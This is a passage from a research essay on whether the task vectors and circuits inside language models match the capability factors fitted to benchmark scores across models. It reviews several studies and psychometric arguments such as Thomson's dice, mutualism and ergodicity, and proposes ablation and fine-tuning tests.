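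The values depend on the layer. The 0.66 fell to 0.51 when Hsu and colleagues used a fixed rule of taking the layer 60% of the way through the network. One broad dimension may also account for much of the agreement. Life satisfaction and peace of mind tend to go together in people, and both tend to be low in people who are lonely or anxious. A model that only represented traits as good or bad for a person would match much of that pattern. Removing this dimension from both tables would be equivalent to removing the general factor from benchmark scores.

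The base models show that a model's behaviour can have a structure that isn't visible in the cosines between its vectors, so a mismatch between the two should be interpreted with care. Hsu and colleagues also gave each model a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to predict the rest. The 14-billion-parameter base model reproduced the human pattern of correlations in exaggerated form, although its trait directions matched that pattern at only 0.13. A linear probe could also recover the relevant information from its activations.

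The causal evidence is limited. Adding one set of directions to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama shifted its answers in a pattern that matched the human correlations at 0.28 (p = 0.009). With directions extracted as described above, the match was 0.14 (p = 0.216). Hsu and colleagues treat both results as exploratory and don't claim that the models use these directions to predict a student's answers.

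### The remaining gaps

| Study | Internal or substitute measure | Compared with | Sample | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | Overlap of sparse autoencoder features | Score correlations | 8 benchmarks, probably 26 checkpoints | 0.684, or 0.755 given MMLU | No significance test or text baseline, and few benchmarks |
| Wu and colleagues | Perplexity signatures | Score correlations and text similarity | 32 models, 89 benchmarks | Signatures vary more than either | Signatures are selected to predict the scores |
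| Kim and Lee | Directions separating right from wrong answers | The same directions in other models and benchmarks | 50 models, 3 benchmarks | Up to 0.87 within a benchmark, near 0 between benchmarks | Only three pairs of benchmarks |
| Kim and colleagues | Damage from removing parameters | Ten predefined abilities | 3 models, 10 benchmarks | Most benchmarks depend on several abilities | No score correlations or fitted factors |
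| Bhandari and colleagues | Communities of skills that share modules | Predefined cognitive functions | 3 related models | No clear match | Categories are not fitted to scores |
| Momentè and colleagues | Weight-space task vectors | Transfer after fine-tuning | 1 model, 15 tasks | Overlap identifies the game but not the transfer | Few listed pairs and small test sets |
| Hsu and colleagues | Cosines between trait directions | Correlations between traits in people | 14 models, 16 subscales | Up to 0.66 in instruction-tuned models, at most 0.14 in base models | Concerns traits in people, not capabilities of models |

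## What a match or a mismatch would show

Comparing task vectors with capability factors relates a property of one model to a property of a population of models, so neither one's structure implies the other's. Factors exist only because models differ. If a hundred identical copies of a model took the same benchmarks, they would all get the same scores and there would be no variation to fit factors to, but each copy would still have all its task vectors.

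### Separate mechanisms, correlated scores

Suppose that language models add numbers with one set of components and name capital cities with another, and that the two task vectors are perpendicular. Each tenfold increase in training compute raises accuracy by 10 points on addition and 5 points on capitals. Other differences between models add independent variation, with standard deviations of 5 and 2.5 points. If the base-10 logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the models, the scores correlate at

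$$r = \frac{(10\sigma)(5\sigma)}{\sqrt{(100\sigma^2+25)(25\sigma^2+6.25)}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+0.25}$$

The correlation is 0.8 for a varied sample with $\sigma = 1$ and 0.2 for models with similar budgets, say $\sigma = 0.25$. The models' internal mechanisms are the same in both samples, and the cosine is zero in both. Real scores probably behave largely like this, because the first component that Ruan and colleagues report closely follows the logarithm of compute.

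### Similar vectors, diverging scores

Naming the capital of an American state and naming the capital of a Chinese province ask for the same operation, so their task vectors could be almost identical. Scores on the two tasks could still be negatively correlated, because knowledge limits the scores and models have different knowledge. For example, if two models trained mostly on English text score 90% and 80% on the states but 50% and 40% on the provinces, while two trained mostly on Chinese text score 60% and 50% on the states and 90% and 80% on the provinces, the correlation across the four models is −0.84.

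Within each pair, the model that does better on one task also does better on the other, so subtracting each pair's average would change the correlation to +1. Developers of real models rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to make this correction.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a real pair of tasks that GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, performs with a largely shared mechanism but very different scores. In one task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both.

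GPT-2 Medium gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time, but it gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The attention heads that suppressed the wrong name in the name task were also active in the colour task, but there they suppressed the options almost indiscriminately. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the process more like the one for names, accuracy on colours rose to 93.7%.

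However, two tasks can differ widely in accuracy and still correlate across models. If every model scored 50 points lower on colours than on names, the correlation would be perfect. Deciding whether this pair belongs with the state and province capitals would require scores from many models.

### Thomson's dice

Psychologists met the same problem a century ago. Charles Spearman had argued that mental tests correlate because they all depend on one general ability. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, replied with dice. Each of his ten imaginary tests had its own set of dice, and a boy's score on a test was the sum of that set. Some dice counted toward several tests. Two tests with $n_i$ and $n_j$ dice, of which $l$ are in common, correlate at

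$$r_{ij} = \frac{l}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

Two of the tests, for example, had 20 and 21 dice with five in common, which gives a correlation of 0.24. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted toward only one test. No die counted toward more than five tests, so there was nothing like a general factor.

Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. On Spearman's main criterion, where a value near 1 indicated a general factor, the results averaged 1.04. Thomson also calculated the correlations for a similar set of tests in which 19 dice counted toward every test. These correlations differed from those of the first set by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two sets apart. He claimed to have shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors, not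 that the general factor was refuted.

Thomson had chosen this arrangement of dice to make his point. *A gaggle of g's*, a critical account of the dispute, traces how he later developed it into a theory of "sampled bonds", in which each test draws on a sample of many small processes. If test $i$ uses a random fraction $p_i$ of $N$ processes, two tests share $N p_i p_j$ of them on average, and the formula for dice becomes

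$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i \cdot N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

A single general factor with loadings of $\sqrt{p_i}$ would produce exactly this pattern. A test with a loading of 0.8 would use 64% of the processes.

Thomson's formula for dice is also a cosine. If each test is represented by a list with a 1 for every die it uses and a 0 for every other die, the cosine between two lists is $l/\sqrt{n_i n_j}$, where $l$ is the number of dice the two tests share and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of dice each uses. If language models worked like the dice, the overlap between two tasks' components would equal the correlation between their scores, even though no component served every task. So even a perfect match would not show that a capability factor is a single thing inside the model.

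The equality depends on the dice varying independently from one boy to the next. Training compute violates this assumption because it improves many processes at once, so even tasks with no components in common become correlated.

### Skills that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that mental abilities correlate because they help one another develop. They call this mutualism, a term from ecology. The level $x_i$ of each process grows according to

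$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the speed of growth, $K_i$ is the level that the process would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much process $j$ helps process $i$.

They simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each and drew every $K_i$ independently. Without mutual help, the processes were uncorrelated. When every $M_{ij}$ was 0.05, the correlations came out near 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well. The reason is clear from the point where growth stops. Setting the equation to zero gives $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}x_j$, which for these values works out as

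$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\sum_j K_j}{1.05}$$

All of a person's processes therefore include the same total, and the correlation between two processes is 0.51. But the total is not a common cause, since one person's total may be high because of memory and another's because of language.

Something similar could happen while a language model is trained. Learning to code might help a model learn mathematics, and vice versa, so that models good at one tend to be good at the other. This mutualism could lead to either a mismatch or a match. If the finished model still used separate components for the two tasks, a strong factor would coexist with a mismatch. If the tasks helped each other by building components that both use, the result would be a match.

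### Molenaar's argument about individuals

Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, describe a more general result from the psychologist Peter Molenaar. They summarize his 2004 work as showing that findings about differences between people rarely transfer to the structure of an individual person, or vice versa. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster.

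The two structures agree when the process is *ergodic*, meaning that one person followed over time behaves statistically like a sample of many people. This requires, roughly, that everyone follows the same process and that its statistics stay constant. Molenaar and Campbell say in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions. Language models also seem unlikely to meet them, because developers train them on different data with different methods, and each model improves as it trains.

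The gap is even wider for task vectors, because Molenaar compared variation between people with variation within one person, whereas a cosine between task vectors doesn't measure variation in performance at all. The closest equivalent to his within-person data would be one model's scores at many points during training. Subtracting the general upward trend and correlating the remaining fluctuations would give a third task-by-task table. If this table agreed with the correlations across models but the cosines did not, the factors would describe variation within a model as well as between models, and the mismatch would come from using task vectors as the internal measure.

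### Knowing which task to do and being able to do it

A task vector may encode which task to do without encoding how well the model can do it. For example, a model can identify the task as translation into French and still produce the wrong word. If benchmark scores depend mainly on the ability to carry out a task once the model has identified it, we have little reason to expect the similarity of task vectors to follow the correlations between scores.

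Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors can represent the right relation even when the model's answer is wrong. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, the lexical task heads describe the task, while the outputs of separate *retrieval heads* contain the answer, such as "Tokyo" for a question about Japan's capital.

Even information about correctness may have little effect on the answer. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran 16 models from eight families on 800 problems, divided equally among mathematics, science, everyday situations and common misconceptions. They trained a linear classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict whether another model would. These predictions were right 66% of the time. Removing the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% of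 answers.

That number comes from five problems, the only ones that all 14 of the smaller models solved. On 224 problems that at least ten of the 14 solved, 5.5% of answers changed. Both tests used problems that are easy for most models, and answers to those are probably the hardest to change. The classifiers were also weak, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing directions that predict correctness so poorly could hardly have changed many answers.

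Usama and Chang's other measurements are better evidence that more similar models aren't always more competent. They compared models by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained networks (0.612), so a high CKA doesn't require competence.

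Some evidence also counts against the objection. Yang and colleagues found that prompts with correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and more strongly, than prompts with wrong answers. In 14 of 17 tasks, the number or strength of these heads rose with accuracy as examples were added to the prompt. Strengthening the lexical task heads made some failed prompts succeed and led more retrieval heads to produce the right answer.

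But cosine similarity ignores vector length. If competence depends on how strongly the model represents a task, an internal similarity matrix built from cosines omits that information. Some of the failures also came from misidentifying the task. After seeing the example "Hwasong-6: North Korea", a model that had to name a product's maker sometimes named the product's country instead.

The best evidence that shared mechanisms predict success comes from arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

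1. Pair each problem $x$, such as 44 + 22, with a version $x'$ in which every sign is reversed, here 44 − 22.
2. Record the model's own answers to both, and let $M$ measure how strongly it prefers the answer to the original.
3. Score each feed-forward unit by $(a_i(x)-a_i(x'))\,\nabla_i M$, which estimates how much of the preference would return if the unit's activation $a_i$ in the reversed problem took its value from the original.
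4. Average the scores for problems in digits, and call the top 1% of units the numeric circuit.
5. Find the top 1% of units for each verbal format, and divide the number of units in both sets by the number in either.

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
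| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units in each set are shared. Two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.005.

The correlations across 13 models could partly reflect general ability, since better models may both reuse more units and score higher on everything. Comparing problems within a single model avoids this. In English, 12 of the 13 models used the numeric circuit significantly more on problems they solved than on problems they failed, with a median correlation of 0.38. The same was true of 11 models in Spanish (median 0.32) and 9 in Italian (median 0.29). Accuracy was almost zero when a model barely used the circuit, but using it did not guarantee a right answer.

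The scores in step 3 are only estimates, so De Varda and colleagues also replaced the circuit's activations directly. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, restoring the numeric circuit affected the model's preference more on problems the model solved than on problems it did not. The relationship was much weaker for random units. But the circuit was not the best predictor of correctness. In Llama-3.1-8B, it accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness in English and 5.3% in Spanish, while the model's uncertainty about its next token accounted for 11.9% and 20.4%.

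The study compares formats of one skill, so it gives little evidence on whether two skills, such as addition and translation, share components. It also doesn't fully separate identifying a task from doing it. The paired problems differ in their signs as well as their answers, so some of the selected units may encode whether to add or subtract.

Sorting the models' errors could separate task recognition from ability. If the task is to give the opposite of "hot", a model that answers "chaud" has mistaken the task for translation into French, while one that answers "dry" has recognized the task but chosen the wrong word. Scores that leave out errors from mistaking the task would mostly measure ability. If task vectors matched the original scores but not these, the match would come from task recognition.

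A vector that only selects a task could still tell us about competence if tasks with similar vectors also use the same components to produce their answers. The objection therefore makes a match less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is also a good reason to build a second internal similarity matrix from the units that produce the answers, and to compare both matrices with the scores.

### Disabling components and measuring the damage

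A stronger test is to disable the components behind one task and measure how much worse the model does on every other task. *Benchmark Profiling* did something similar for predefined abilities, but a comparison with capability factors would start from the tasks themselves.

1. Find the heads and feed-forward units with the largest effect on task $i$, using one set of prompts.
2. Replace their activations with their averages over many unrelated prompts.
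3. Measure the loss $D_{ij}$ on each task $j$ with new prompts, again as the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears.
4. Average $D_{ij}$ and $D_{ji}$, since correlations between scores have no direction.
5. Compare the resulting matrix with the task correlations that the factors imply, by the same RSA and shuffling of tasks as for the cosines.

All the comparisons are within one model, so differences in training compute and data can't cause the pattern of damage. The test also requires that the model use the shared components, whereas two vectors can be similar even if the model doesn't use them.

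The main danger is mistaking general damage to the model for a link between two tasks. When Usama and Chang switched off single attention heads, disabling the most important head in one model changed 63% of the model's answers to problems it had solved, which they attribute to the head's general importance. Disabling the same number of random components in the same layers shows how much damage to expect from any intervention of that size. One can also subtract the average of each row and column of $D$. If disabling the components for opposites lowers performance by 30% on most tasks but by 50% on synonyms, only the additional 20 points concern the relationship between opposites and synonyms.

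A drawback of this correction is that it would flatten the matrix under the random version of Thomson's theory, in which disabling everything that task $i$ uses removes the same fraction $p_i$ of every other task's processes. Van der Maas and colleagues list a related objection to the theory, that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments where sampling predicts general ones. Reporting $D$ before and after the correction is therefore worthwhile. Disabling small groups of components could also show whether one group serves nearly all tasks or different groups serve different overlapping sets of tasks.

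A small loss is harder to interpret. Other components sometimes take over when one fails, so the model may normally use a component even if it performs almost as well without it.

### Training on one task and testing the others

The second causal test is to fine-tune copies of one model, each on a different task, and measure the gains on the other tasks, as Momentè and colleagues did for dialogue games. This comes closest to testing mutualism, since it measures whether learning one task helps with another. Like the first test, it holds the original model's size and training fixed.

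Fine-tuning also teaches answer formats and general habits. The gain on task $j$ should therefore be measured against a copy fine-tuned for as long on unrelated material in the same format:

$$T_{ij} = P_j^{(\text{trained on } i)} - P_j^{(\text{trained on control})}$$

This removes the benefit of extra training and of practice with the format. Repeating each run with the data in a different order shows how much of $T_{ij}$ is due to chance, and using tasks of similar difficulty avoids gains that are low only because scores were already near the maximum. As with the damage matrix, one would average $T_{ij}$ and $T_{ji}$ before comparing the table with the factors.

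The two tests can give different results because disabling components tests what the finished model uses, while fine-tuning tests what it can learn. For example, under mutualism with separate components, training on code would improve mathematics, but disabling the components for code would leave mathematics intact. Both tests need to be repeated in several models because a capability factor describes a population of models.

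The conclusions in the table depend on reliable matrices and on controls for format, text similarity and difficulty. Causal support means that the damage or gains follow the capability factors more closely than expected by chance.

| Task vectors and capability factors | Causal support | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Yes | The factors have a counterpart inside the models. If the support comes from disabling components, tasks on the same factor use some of the same ones, though no single component need serve them all. |
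| Match | No | Task vectors may help to predict scores, but the agreement could come from a shared cause such as training data. It doesn't show that the tasks share a mechanism. |
| Mismatch | Yes | Task vectors are the wrong internal measure, perhaps because they identify tasks without reflecting ability. Damage that follows the factors points to shared components. Gains alone point to skills that help one another during training. |
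| Mismatch | No | The factors probably describe differences between models, such as compute and training data, more than how any one model organizes its tasks. Backup components could still hide a shared mechanism. |
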